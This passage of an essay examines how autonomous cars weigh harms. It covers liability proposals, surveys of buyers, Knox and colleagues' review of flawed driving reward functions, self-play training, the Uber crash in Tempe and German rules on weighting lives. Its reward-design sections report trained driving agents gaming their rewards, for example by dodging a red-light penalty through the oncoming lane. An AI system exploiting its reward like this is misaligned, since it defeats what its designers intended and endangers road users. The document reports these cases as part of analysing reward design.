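Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, would judge the fleet's overall performance rather than a single crash, because all cars that run the same software in effect share one driver. According to NYU Law's *Rules of the Road* (2017), a manufacturer might avoid liability under his proposal if fleet data show that its cars are at least twice as safe as conventional ones.

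The manufacturer would still have to warn buyers about the remaining risk, which it could do by disclosing the cost of insuring the car. It would stay liable for faulty hardware and programming errors, and probably for hacking. Geistfeld would also let people sue a manufacturer that failed to treat its customers and bystanders equally when it designed the car. Two federal regulations, one on testing before sale and one on disclosure, would make these duties uniform across the country.

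This exemption would give companies the certainty they want, and a delay in replacing human drivers could lead to more deaths. But it weakens the incentive to get hard choices right once a fleet has passed the test. Suppose human drivers would have injured 100 people over some distance and a company's cars injure 30. If a new version of the software injures 45 because it stays in its lane too often when children run out, the company owes nothing for the extra 15, because its cars are still more than twice as safe as human drivers. In a 2019 article, Casey calls a blanket exemption "fatally flawed". Lemley and Casey also doubt that it makes sense to leave injured people without a remedy.

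### Paying the state

In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argues that ordinary strict liability fails to make companies count every injury when two automated cars collide. In his example, A and B each lose $25,000 in a crash, for a social cost of $50,000. Under ordinary strict liability, A pays for B's loss and B pays for A's, so each ends up $25,000 out of pocket, just as they would with no liability at all.

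Shavell's remedy is to have each side pay its damages to the state instead of to the other side:

| Rule | Own loss that A bears | Damages that A pays | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $25,000 | $0 | $25,000 |
| Strict liability to the victim | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Strict liability to the state | $25,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |

The result is the same if manufacturers pay. They would recover their expected damages through a charge for each mile driven, so people would travel less in risky places and bad weather and look for safer cars. Under a negligence rule, manufacturers would make cars safe enough to escape liability, but people would travel too much because nobody would charge them for the harm their trips did to others.

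The table also has an odd implication for weights. With no liability, A has reason to want a car that protects only its own passengers. If A pays B and B pays A, A's reason is to protect only the people in the other car, because someone else will pay for any injury to A. Only the third rule gives both sets of people their full weight. (In practice, no one is indifferent to a broken spine because a cheque will follow.)

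Shavell also gives a more general argument for strict liability. Courts can't set a sensible standard for every decision that goes into a car, such as whether its sensors should detect black ice. A company that has to pay for the harm regardless of fault will consider all of these decisions. The weight on a head-on crash is another decision that a judge would be poorly placed to make.

But the model assumes that every car drives itself and that every accident involves exactly two cars. The child on the two-lane road has no car and owes nobody damages, so ordinary strict liability already makes the company count her injury in full. Having the company pay the state instead would add nothing to that incentive, and her family would have to rely on their own insurance. Shavell thinks such insurance is widespread and compensates people more cheaply than lawsuits do, but a family with poor insurance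 or none could be left with much of the cost.

### Between the bill and the planner

Lemley and Casey support cost internalisation but explain why it may not work. Courts first have to decide which company should pay. One firm may have designed the software, another collected the training data and a third bought the car, and someone may have modified it since. Each will blame the others. A company that expects someone else to pay has no reason to change its weights, even if it turns out to be wrong. The problem is smaller for robotaxis, where a company such as Waymo both writes the software and runs the service.

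The company then has to predict the harms and what courts will award for them. Tort law mostly leaves the amount to juries, who often disagree about what the same injury is worth, and awards for a death are usually well below the value that US agencies put on preventing one. Jurors may also react to a company's decision to write down its weights. *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (Marchant and Bazzi, 2020) concludes that manufacturers are right to worry about the extent of their liability. A company that overestimates its liability may keep a useful car off the road, and one that underestimates it will accept too much risk.

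Even an accurate estimate has no effect until somebody puts it into the software. A verdict won't change how a planner that minimises travel time drives unless an engineer converts dollars into the units the planner uses. A $10 million award doesn't determine how large the penalty for a collision should be in training. Raising that penalty may also have unwanted effects on a learned planner, such as making it refuse to turn across traffic.

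People within a company also have different aims. Lemley and Casey remark that programmers aren't economists and may resent interference from the legal department, while the sales department may have its own targets. Managers may decide that reaching the market first is worth some injuries. One $10 million award spread over Waymo's 200 million miles comes to 5 cents a mile, which a company competing for customers could easily decide to accept.

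### What buyers want

Extra sales can also outweigh the cost of liability. Suppose a car that always puts its passengers first injures two more pedestrians a year across the whole fleet, and the company pays $20 million in damages. If this helps the company sell 20,000 more cars at a profit of $2,000 each, it makes $40 million, which is $20 million more than it pays in damages. Lemley and Casey warn that lost sales could "swamp" liability in this way, although they add that a company whose cars run over children will also have trouble with its public image.

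Casey's *Amoral Machines* reports that in October 2016 a Mercedes-Benz executive, Christoph von Hugo, implied that the company's future cars would put saving the people inside ahead of saving pedestrians. After criticism, the company insisted within days that he had been misquoted and that it aimed for the highest possible safety for all road users.

Surveys suggest that many buyers would have agreed with him, at least about their own car. For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff ran six online surveys about cars that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good. Science News reported that the surveys ran between June and November 2015, with 1,928 participants in the United States. Participants approved of such "utilitarian" cars and wanted other people to buy them, but preferred cars for themselves that would protect their passengers at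 all costs. They also disapproved of laws that would make cars utilitarian, and the surveys found that such laws would make them less willing to buy one.

If that is how people behave, a law meant to save pedestrians could keep people driving themselves and lead to more deaths than it prevents. But the participants were asked about a product hardly anyone could buy, and people who say they prefer to protect themselves may choose differently once they see the price. The scenarios also made the sacrifice explicit, whereas a real planner mostly shifts small probabilities. Kurt Gray, a psychologist who commented on the results for Science News, thought that even cars that always protected their passengers would reduce accidents, because they wouldn't speed, text or drive drunk.

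Robotaxis weaken the pressure further. A passenger who takes one for a ten-minute ride doesn't choose its weights and probably never hears about them. The company would lose customers if its cars were known to sacrifice passengers, but it is also responsible for harm to people outside them.

One response is to let passengers choose. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) proposes a dial that passengers could set anywhere from altruistic to egoistic, with an impartial setting in between. A fully egoistic car would always brake in its lane for the child on the two-lane road, because a head-on crash could hurt its passenger and hitting the child probably wouldn't. Since the passenger would have chosen the setting, a court could make them pay damages. Lemley and Casey warn that owners who adjust a car to run over pedestrians to save themselves may try to hide it.

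Gogoll and Müller (2017) argue for a single compulsory setting in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting*. Whatever other people choose, each passenger is a little safer in an egoistic car. But passengers also encounter other people's cars, including when they walk or cycle. If everyone chooses the egoistic setting, everyone may face more risk than if every car took everyone's safety into account. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the standard solution is a rule that binds everyone. Participants in the 2016 study disliked this kind of rule. Geistfeld's duty to treat customers and bystanders equally would have a similar effect without requiring a legislature to choose the setting, because a manufacturer that sold an egoistic mode would risk being sued.

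### Whether liability has changed the software

The best-documented changes to driving software came through regulators. Cruise recalled its pullover software before a court awarded damages, and Waymo updated how its cars respond to school buses while under scrutiny from NHTSA. Fear of lawsuits may have played a part in both cases, but a company that faces a recall or the loss of its permit has more urgent reasons to act.

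If deterrence works, companies would change their weights before anyone sued, so there would be few verdicts. That makes it hard to tell whether deterrence is working without seeing the weights. A court case could make some of them public, but a company can also settle and keep them private.

The clearest example of a planner that accounts for legal blame is an older one, the nuTonomy rulebooks. Censi and colleagues gave priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault, partly because of liability. In their simulation with both lanes blocked, that priority kept the car in its lane, where the impact was faster than if it had swerved. Staying in the lane would have given the manufacturer a better defence in court but made the crash worse for the people in both vehicles.

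## Can the right weights be found?

Engineers who train driving software by reinforcement learning have been choosing outcome weights for years, because the software needs a score to learn from. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers on this kind of training to check how well engineers had chosen the weights. The team, mostly from Bosch and the University of Texas at Austin, studied ten of the papers closely and usually had to ask the original researchers for details that the publications left out.

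### When a crash scores higher than parking

Their simplest test compares two trips. In one, the car drives perfectly until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Almost everyone would prefer the second trip, but seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison gave the crash a higher score. (One of the seven was for a racing game, where crashes matter less.)

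Dosovitskiy and colleagues published one of these functions in 2017 with CARLA, a driving simulator. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for wrecking the car. On a one-kilometre trip, a crash at the halfway point scores 501 and staying parked scores 0. The crash is still penalised indirectly, because it ends the trip and forfeits the points for the remaining 500 metres. But that loss shrinks as the car gets closer to its destination, and is almost zero just before it arrives.

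Liang and colleagues (2018) deducted 100 points for hitting a pedestrian and another 100 for each tenth of a second that the car overlapped the opposite lane. A one-second swerve over the line therefore drew the same penalty as hitting ten pedestrians. A collision also ended the trip, which made its effective penalty larger, but nobody choosing weights for the child on the two-lane road would start from that ratio.

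Two functions ranked parking above a certain crash, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk of a crash they would accept. They looked for the success rate *p* at which driving and staying put have the same expected score *G*:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

One of the two functions comes from Isele and colleagues (2018), who trained a car to cross a junction. It deducts 0.01 points for every fifth of a second and 10 for a collision, and awards 1 point for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume that the crossing is 20 metres long and takes 4 seconds, with a time limit of 20 seconds. A successful crossing then scores 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. A crash halfway scores −10 − 0.1, or −10.1, and waiting until time runs out scores −1. The success rate is therefore:

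$$p = \frac{-1-(-10.1)}{0.8-(-10.1)} = \frac{9.1}{10.9} \approx 0.835$$

That is about five successful crossings for every crash. Five crossings and half of a failed one add up to about 110 metres, so a car that crashes every 110 metres scores as well as one that stays put. For the other function, which Cai and colleagues (2019) used for driving through crowds, the equivalent figure is about one kilometre per crash. Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk Americans aged 16 or 17 drive about 2,000 times that distance between crashes.

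A car trained on such a function won't necessarily crash that often, because fewer crashes always earn a higher score. The calculation shows how much danger the car would accept to avoid waiting. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers. To hold the car to the same record, Isele's function would have to deduct about 75 million for a collision instead of 10. Junctions are more dangerous than the average stretch of road, so this comparison overstates the gap, but the gap would still be very large.

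Researchers have a practical reason to keep the crash penalty low. Untrained software crashes constantly, and if each crash subtracts millions of points, it soon learns never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, or starting with software that can already drive.

These comparisons are two of the eight checks they propose. A function that fails any of the first four is flawed, while failing any of the others is a warning.

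| Check | What can go wrong | Finding or example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Points for a style of driving instead of for results | 13 of 19 papers |
| Order of preference | The worse trip scores higher | 7 of 9 functions |
| Indifference point | The function tolerates too many crashes | All 9 functions |
| Loopholes | The car earns points in ways nobody intended | A racing car that always kept to the middle of the track |
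| Missing results | Something that matters has no weight | Passengers' comfort |
| Double counting | Two terms penalise the same harm | Collisions and repair bills |
| Trial and error | Engineers adjust the weights until the car drives acceptably | All 8 teams that described their methods |
| Incomplete description | Readers can't reconstruct the task | 9 of 10 papers |

Reward shaping causes trouble because the habits it encourages are good only most of the time. A penalty for changing lanes usually keeps a car steady, but it also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving oddly. Much of the remaining trouble comes from choosing weights by trial and error. The researchers picked numbers that got their software to learn, and hardly any of them were trying to state how bad a crash is. For that reason, the results are weaker evidence against weights in general, and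 a company can't simply borrow published ones.

### Where better numbers could come from

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that engineers can add up minutes, repairs and injuries without inventing an exchange rate for each pair. Governments already do this for deaths, using the value of a statistical life, which is the sum a society is treated as willing to pay to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated) sets it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

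If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. This figure doesn't put a price on any particular person. At $25 an hour, it equals about 65 years of a passenger's time. The Google inventors' illustrative numbers equated hitting a pedestrian with about a week of a passenger's time.

A planner could use this value to decide how slowly to pass a school, weighing danger against delay. It helps much less in deciding whether to swerve, because both a head-on crash and hitting the child can kill. Doubling the value of a life doubles the weight of both outcomes and leaves the choice unchanged. The value also comes from what people would pay to reduce their own risk, and nobody has asked the oncoming driver to accept more risk. Officials can disagree about the value too. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids'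 Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission doubled it for people under 18 in 2024 and dropped that policy in February 2026.

For the swerve, the planner mainly needs to estimate how many people each crash would injure and how severely. Injury scales provide a measure of severity. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) values injuries as fractions of a death, from 0.003 for a minor injury through 0.105 for a serious one to 0.593 for a critical one. This puts a serious injury at about $1.5 million today.

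Suppose that hitting the child at a given speed has a 40 per cent chance of killing her and the same chance of seriously injuring her, for an expected loss of about $6.3 million. Suppose also that a head-on crash gives each of two people a 10 per cent chance of death and a 30 per cent chance of serious injury, for an expected loss of about $3.7 million. Hitting the child then gets 1.7 times the weight of the head-on crash, and an engineer can defend the weights by citing crash records.

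The scale also shows a weakness in the Munich planner, which estimates the chance of a "serious injury or worse" as one category, combining injuries valued at $1.5 million with deaths valued at $14.2 million. But severity scales mostly rank injuries by the threat to life, so they can understate a lasting disability. Doctors assign the level after examining the patient, while the planner has to predict it from speeds and angles. The values for injuries can also lag behind the value for deaths. NHTSA's *Value of Statistical Life 2009 Dollars* records that when the government raised the value of a death to $6.0 million, nobody had worked out new relative values for injuries, so the agency adjusted its old estimates in the meantime.

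Court awards are a poor basis for the weights, even though they look more realistic because companies actually pay them. Juries are unpredictable, and in many American states damages for a death depend heavily on the income the family has lost, rather than only on the severity of the harm. Weights based on these awards would therefore treat hitting a child or a pensioner as less serious than hitting a high earner. Many cases also end in private settlements, so the public awards are not a representative sample.

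Surveys can ask about the exact choice the planner faces, but the answers depend on how researchers ask the question. The Americans who approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good wanted a different kind of car for themselves, and an engineer can't program a car to satisfy both preferences. People also find it hard to say how many times worse one outcome is than another, especially when each is very unlikely. Surveys seem better at showing which weights the public would find outrageous than at supplying the weights themselves.

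The remaining option is to infer the weights from how people drive, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose drivers slow from 30 to 25 mph over half a mile near a playground, which adds 12 seconds to their trip. If slowing down lowers the chance of hitting a child by one in ten million, they act as if avoiding such a collision is worth at least 120 million seconds, or almost four years, of their time. But if the drivers believe that it lowers the chance by one in a million, the same behaviour implies less than five months. The speeds alone don't show which estimate the drivers had in mind.

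Emergencies are even harder to interpret. A driver who hits a dog may have judged swerving too dangerous, reacted too late or never seen the dog. Knox and colleagues add that most methods still need someone to list the results that matter before the software can estimate their weights. They also see no way to compare the learned weights with the true ones, since nobody knows what those are. Their own checks can catch the worst errors, such as a function that gives a crash a higher score than parking.

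### Weights without a list of victims

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained driving software without choosing a single set of weights. They used self-play, in which copies of the software practise against one another. Their simulator, Gigaflow, put up to 150 road users in each simulated world, and a full training run covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

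Each simulated driver earns points for reaching its waypoints and destination, moving forward, and staying centred and aligned in its lane. It loses points for collisions (more at high speed), leaving the road, uncomfortable acceleration, reversing, crossing a stop line on red and taking time. The researchers draw most of these weights at random for each driver and feed them to the network as inputs. Some drivers are therefore cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a very few drive against traffic.

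An engineer can change these inputs without retraining the network. Lowering the weight on red lights, for example, makes the same software more likely to run them. This removes a common objection to weights inside a learned planner, that they are hard to adjust.

The reward has a single collision term for vehicles and pedestrians. The network receives other road users as boxes with a position, direction, speed and size, so a large dog and a small child would produce much the same input. The dog and the child therefore get roughly equal weight, though nobody decided that they should. Sisask et al., who are adapting the method for use in Tartu, Estonia, also leave out the type of object, because the sensor software on their real car doesn't distinguish pedestrians from vehicles.

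Their collision penalty is small. At 20 metres per second (45 mph), the largest deduction is 3 points, the same as the reward for reaching 12 waypoints. The waypoints are about five seconds apart, so a crash at that speed cancels the reward for about a minute of driving. It also ends the run, so the car loses whatever it would have earned later. The earlier simulated driver that scored 0.25 for arriving after a collision fails Knox's first comparison even more plainly, because a parked car would score nothing.

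Part of the weight on obeying a rule can also be hidden in the design of the simulation. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, for example, limited red lights to 10 seconds during training. The learning method counts later rewards for less than immediate ones, so a long enough wait could make running the light worthwhile. With short waits, simulated drivers with a heavy penalty for running red lights never had a reason to do so.

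Other systems learn by copying human drivers, taking in camera images and producing a path for the car. Such a system may have no penalty for collisions. Training typically rewards it for staying close to the path the human took, so an error of half a metre counts the same next to a child as on an empty road. The system learns whatever balance of speed and caution the recorded drivers had.

But those drivers rarely get into trouble. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) starts two versions of one driving network close to the edge of the road. The version trained by self-play slows down and steers back into its lane, while the one trained on human driving doesn't correct enough and leaves the road. Such positions come up often in self-play but seldom in recordings of skilled drivers. PlusAI, a maker of automated trucks, gives the same reason for using self-play in its *Self-Play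 Reinforcement Learning* (2026), noting that a person can drive for years without meeting a particular dangerous situation.

Self-play has the opposite weakness. *SPACeR* (2025) notes that a driver that only maximises its reward may behave in ways people on the road can't predict, and therefore adds a reward for driving as a model of human traffic would.

Even a little human data can help. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a driver that practised on 100 maps had an at-fault collision rate of 28.9 per cent when the surrounding traffic followed a standard formula. Adding half an hour of recorded human driving cut this to 16.8 per cent, but adding three hours only cut it to 21.8. Practice on more varied roads helped much more, with 50,000 maps and no human data bringing the rate down to 3.8 per cent. Someone must also set a weight for how strongly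 to pull the driver towards human habits.

### One second in Tempe

A threshold can also act as a weight, and its designers may not notice. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

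The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then switched between the two several times before settling on a bicycle. Whenever the label changed, the software ignored her previous positions when predicting her path, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

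The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then began what Uber called "action suppression", a one-second pause in which it did not brake while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or the human operator took over. Uber had added the pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. The operator got no alert when the pause began. She had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

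The pause sets a price on false alarms. Let *P* be the probability that the hazard is real, *D* the extra harm from waiting a second if it is, and *F* the harm from a needless emergency stop. Waiting is better only if:

$$P\,D < (1-P)\,F$$

If one alarm in a hundred is real, the pause makes sense only when losing a second before a collision is less than 99 times as bad as a needless hard stop. When the obstacle may be a person, losing that second seems far more than 99 times as bad. Uber could have replied that an alert operator would brake during the pause, which makes *D* smaller. But the pause was the same length for a person as for a plastic bag, so no one at Uber had to write down a weight for either.

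The software contained two more hidden weights. If its maximum permitted braking couldn't prevent a collision, it would only sound an alert and slow down gradually. It therefore treated a collision at 39 mph as no worse than one at 20 mph. A separate limit on how quickly braking could build up gave weight to a smooth ride. By a rough estimate, braking at once under that limit would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to the low thirties, or to the low twenties under the looser limit that Uber adopted afterwards.

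However, weights weren't the main failure. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its own software was driving. When Uber later simulated the crash with new software, the car identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and stopped in time. No weight on hitting her could have made the car stop in time while the original software predicted she would stay out of the way.

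Uber eventually removed the pause and let the car brake hard even when it could only make a collision less severe. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. If the original designers had written the trade-off as a sum that included impact speed, a reviewer could have questioned the numbers before the car went on the road.

### Whether rough weights are good enough

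Supporters of weights can reply that nobody needs the exact numbers. In the worked swerve, any weight on the child above 364 led to the same choice. Similarly, Sisask et al. found that drivers trained with a very low penalty for leaving the road left it more often, but raising the penalty coefficient beyond 0.25 made no visible difference. Engineers can try a range of weights in simulation and look closely only at the cases where the choice changes.

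The Apple results come closest to a direct comparison of rough weights and hand-written driving rules. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used one network to beat the best previous planners on three public benchmarks, including planners carefully designed by hand for one benchmark. In a separate test, where the network drove among copies of itself with the weights set to favour safety, it averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. That is over three times the distance between police-reported crashes for human drivers, although simulated traffic is easier to drive in.

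This is good evidence that engineers don't have to get every weight right before a car can drive well, but it is weaker evidence against rules. The winning driver had 1.6 billion km of practice, which probably mattered more than the form of its instructions, and its reward included penalties based on traffic law. Self-play may not be essential, as *DriveZero* (2026) finds that it has no consistent advantage over training one car at a time against other traffic.

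The results in Tartu show what can happen when the weights leave a rule out. Sisask et al. gave their driver no reward for yielding to pedestrians. It stopped in 39 per cent of 64 simulated scenes with someone waiting at a crosswalk. When the pedestrian was already walking, it cut in front of them in 15 per cent of cases. At junctions with a side road, it avoided every collision, but the car on the main road gave way more often than the car that was supposed to.

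It also found a loophole at red lights. The penalty applied to a stop line that covered only the lane entering the junction, so the car sometimes avoided the penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. A firm rule against entering a junction on red would have closed the loophole, and so would a better penalty, which the researchers propose. They also suggest a penalty for driving past pedestrians waiting to cross. Yielding to other vehicles at a stop line is harder to score, because they haven't found a general way to tell whether a car has done it.

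More practice may not solve such problems. *CounterPlay* (2026) describes failures to yield and to finish trips on time that persisted after 100 billion steps of self-play, and continuing the training helped little. Its method goes back to a moment before each failure and looks for a different driving style that would have avoided it. This raised scores by nearly 8 points on average compared with continued training, so searching through rough weights for ones that work can help.

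Someone still has to decide what it means for the weights to work. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that CARLA's scoring penalizes running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while another benchmark, nuPlan, ignores red lights. If a company picks its weights by their test results, its choice depends partly on how heavily the test penalizes each kind of failure.

The benchmarks are also least informative about the child on the two-lane road. Pedestrians and cyclists who darted into the road and didn't react when the car tried to avoid them caused 20 per cent of the Apple driver's recorded infractions in CARLA. The researchers blamed the benchmark's limits for these infractions and thought preventing them would require "drastic overfitting" to such scenes. That is a fair criticism of the simulated pedestrians, but a real child may not react either.

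## Comparing lives, persons and animals

Crash records can show how likely an impact is to kill, but not whether it should matter who or what is hit. An outcome weight could differ for a dog, one of a group of five people, a passenger, a cyclist who ran a red light or a nine-year-old, and a legislature could forbid any of these distinctions. German law has unusually specific rules on this.

### What German law requires

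In 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, a group of fourteen experts chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, gave the transport minister twenty rules. Three of them concern unavoidable collisions. Rule 7 puts human life first and requires the car to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person. According to rule 8, nobody can program a genuine choice between one life and another in a way that is "ethically unquestionable".

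Rule 9 strictly forbids any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Under the same rule, people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who don't.

Parliament turned part of this into law in 2021 by adding section 1e to the Road Traffic Act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). Paragraph 2, number 2 requires a self-driving car to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

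- (a) Its design must aim to avoid and reduce damage.
- (b) If harm to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable, it must take their importance into account, and the protection of human life has the highest priority.
- (c) If danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, it must not add any weighting based on personal characteristics.

The Act therefore ranks kinds of interest, such as life and property, but forbids the car to rank people by who they are. The English translation in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) uses "harm" in both (b) and (c), but the German word in (c) is *Gefährdung*, which means endangerment. The difference matters to engineers because a planner compares risks, not known deaths.

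A decree, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), adds technical detail. The car must detect people, animals and things around it, weigh the risks to every interest affected, predict how everything will move, and brake or swerve accordingly. It must assume that other moving vehicles can brake at up to 10 metres per second squared. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors wanted regulators to set this kind of number. In the earlier example of two cars at 45 mph, this assumption would lengthen the safe gap from about 29 metres to 34.

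German law thus already demands something close to a calculation of expected harm, and then restricts what the weights may reflect.

### Animals and property

Hardly anyone disputes that a child's life comes before a dog's, but smaller injuries are harder to rank. Taken literally, rule 7 makes the car kill a dog to spare a passenger a bruise. The Act is more flexible, since it gives top priority only to human life and otherwise makes the decision depend on how important each interest is. Under the Act, a planner could brake hard for the dog and accept a small risk of bruising someone. But hard braking also carries a tiny risk of killing someone, so the priority for life can't be absolute here either.

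The Ethics Commission recognized that ranking people above property could end up harming people. Hitting a road tanker counts as damage to property, but the resulting oil spill may hurt people, and so may property damage that cuts power across a city. The commission kept the rule because engineers could implement it and it seemed likely to prevent the most harm in most cases.

If no person is at risk, the Ethics Commission says the car should protect "highly developed animals" before ordinary property, because animals can feel. Under this rule, the car should scrape an expensive fence to avoid a mixed-breed dog. Minimizing damages under American law would often mean hitting the dog instead, because the fence costs more to replace than the dog would sell for.

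In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Peter Singer argued that similar interests deserve equal consideration whatever the species. If a dog with a crushed pelvis suffers as much as a person would, its pain matters as much. A child's death can still be worse than a dog's, because the child loses plans and decades of life that the dog never had. On this view, the weight a car gives an animal should depend on the animal and not on its owner, so a stray dog counts as much as a pedigree one, and a squirrel also has some weight.

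Such a weight would seldom change a swerve. In the worked example with oncoming traffic, the car stayed in its lane for any animal given a weight below about 364, and the dog was given 50. The weight would matter more on ordinary trips. Slowing from 40 to 30 mph for a mile of forest road at dusk takes an extra 30 seconds, worth about 21 cents at $25 an hour. If this lowers the chance of killing a deer by one in 5,000, slowing is justified for the deer's sake alone when its life is valued at more than about $1,040. A company that counted only its legal bills would slow down to protect its passengers and bodywork, but would give the deer's life no weight.

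Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant hold that we owe duties directly only to beings who can reason, and that cruelty to animals is wrong mainly because it makes people crueller to one another. The Ethics Commission holds that humans have a duty to keep animals from harm, but that animals can't have the same status as people.

It is also unclear which animals should count, because the Commission does not define "highly developed". A car may hit a hundred insects on a summer evening, so a strict ranking that put every animal above the passenger's time would rule out the trip. Weights would work better because they could allow it. If an insect counted for a thousandth of a squirrel, killing a hundred insects would be as bad as a one-in-ten chance of hitting a squirrel.

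### One person or five

The German objection to offsetting lives draws heavily on a court ruling about hijacked aircraft. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed an Aviation Security Act that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a passenger plane if hijackers were about to use it as a weapon. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down that power on 15 February 2006. It held that killing innocent passengers to save people on the ground would treat the passengers as mere instruments, violating their right to life and the human dignity that Article 1 of Germany's constitution makes inviolable. The court also rejected the argument that killing the passengers was justified because they were about to die anyway.

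Suppose a car is heading for five people and could instead turn onto the pavement, where it would hit one. The Ethics Commission thinks this differs from the case of the plane, because engineers write the software before anyone knows who the victims will be. If the software lowers the risk to every road user equally, using it is in everyone's interest beforehand, including the people it later kills. The Commission compares such software to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

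Turning to hit one person instead of five lowers everyone's risk if they are all equally likely to be in any position, but it can raise some people's risk if they aren't. Suppose a million people share the roads, and ten times a year a car must either hit five people or turn and hit one. Cars that never turn kill 50 people a year, and cars that always turn kill 10. If everyone is equally likely to be in any of the six positions, always turning cuts each person's yearly risk of being killed from 50 in a million to 10 in a million. But if the one is nearly always a lone cyclist, and cyclists are rarely among the five, always turning raises cyclists' risk while lowering everyone else's, and cyclists have good reason to object.

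The Ethics Commission does not accept that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, because it considers each individual "sacrosanct". In the next paragraph, it allows that the answer may be different if several lives are already in imminent danger. Its members couldn't agree on this and recommended further study. Kirchmair finds the reasoning confused, which seems a fair criticism.

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek made a serious philosophical case for ignoring the numbers. He pointed out that nobody suffers five deaths. Each of the six people stands to lose one life, so he would toss a coin to give them all the same chance. But a coin toss kills three people on average, while always turning kills one.

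Kirchmair makes a similar point about random programming and argues that the state's duty to protect life, under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, may well favour saving the larger group. In his view the hijacked plane is a misleading model for traffic. Shooting it down means killing the passengers on purpose, whereas a swerve changes the chances that various people get hurt. He cites the European Court of Human Rights on the siege of a Moscow theatre, where the authorities used gas that endangered the hostages as well as the terrorists. The court accepted this partly because the hostages had a real chance of surviving. (The gas was also meant to save them, as Kirchmair concedes, which a person on the pavement could not say of the car.)

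Using probabilities does not remove the need to compare lives. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2019), in *Tod durch Algorithmus?*, restates a dilemma using probabilities. Three pedestrians in the car's lane each face some risk of death or injury. If the car turns onto the pavement, it has an 85 per cent chance of injuring a fourth pedestrian and a 55 per cent chance of killing them.

Suppose three people in the car's lane each have a 20 per cent chance of death if it stays in the lane, and one person on the pavement has a 55 per cent chance if it turns. Staying kills 0.6 people on average and turning kills 0.55, so a planner that minimises expected deaths would turn towards the person on the pavement. That person would have been safe if the car had stayed in its lane, but now faces nearly three times the risk that each person in the lane faced. A planner that limits the worst individual risk would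 stay in the lane. Somebody still has to choose between the two principles, even though no one's death is certain.

The Road Traffic Act neither forbids a car to save the larger group nor requires it to. Two years before the provision became law, Lemley and Casey understood the German position to be that a car heading for an accident may not change its behaviour to prefer one life over another. They objected that this leaves open what the car should do instead, and that "nothing" may often be the worst response.

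Under the 2022 decree, the car must avoid a collision if it can do so by emergency braking or by a swerve that endangers nobody else. So if a child runs out and the opposite lane is empty, the car has to cross the line. If another car is coming, the decree requires weighing the risks but doesn't specify how much danger to the oncoming driver is acceptable, so the manufacturer has to choose a figure. Kirchmair therefore thinks legislators have to "put numbers in the law" if they want to decide such cases themselves.

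### The person who caused the danger

Rule 9 protects people who are not "involved in the generation of mobility risks", but an innocent person can still be involved. Someone sitting on a bench is uninvolved. An oncoming driver who obeys every traffic law still creates risk by driving, so the rule may not cover that driver. On the two-lane road, the German wording therefore gives the oncoming driver less protection than Gerdes's duty of care does. The Ethics Commission does not define "involved", so it is also unclear whether the term includes a child who runs into the road.

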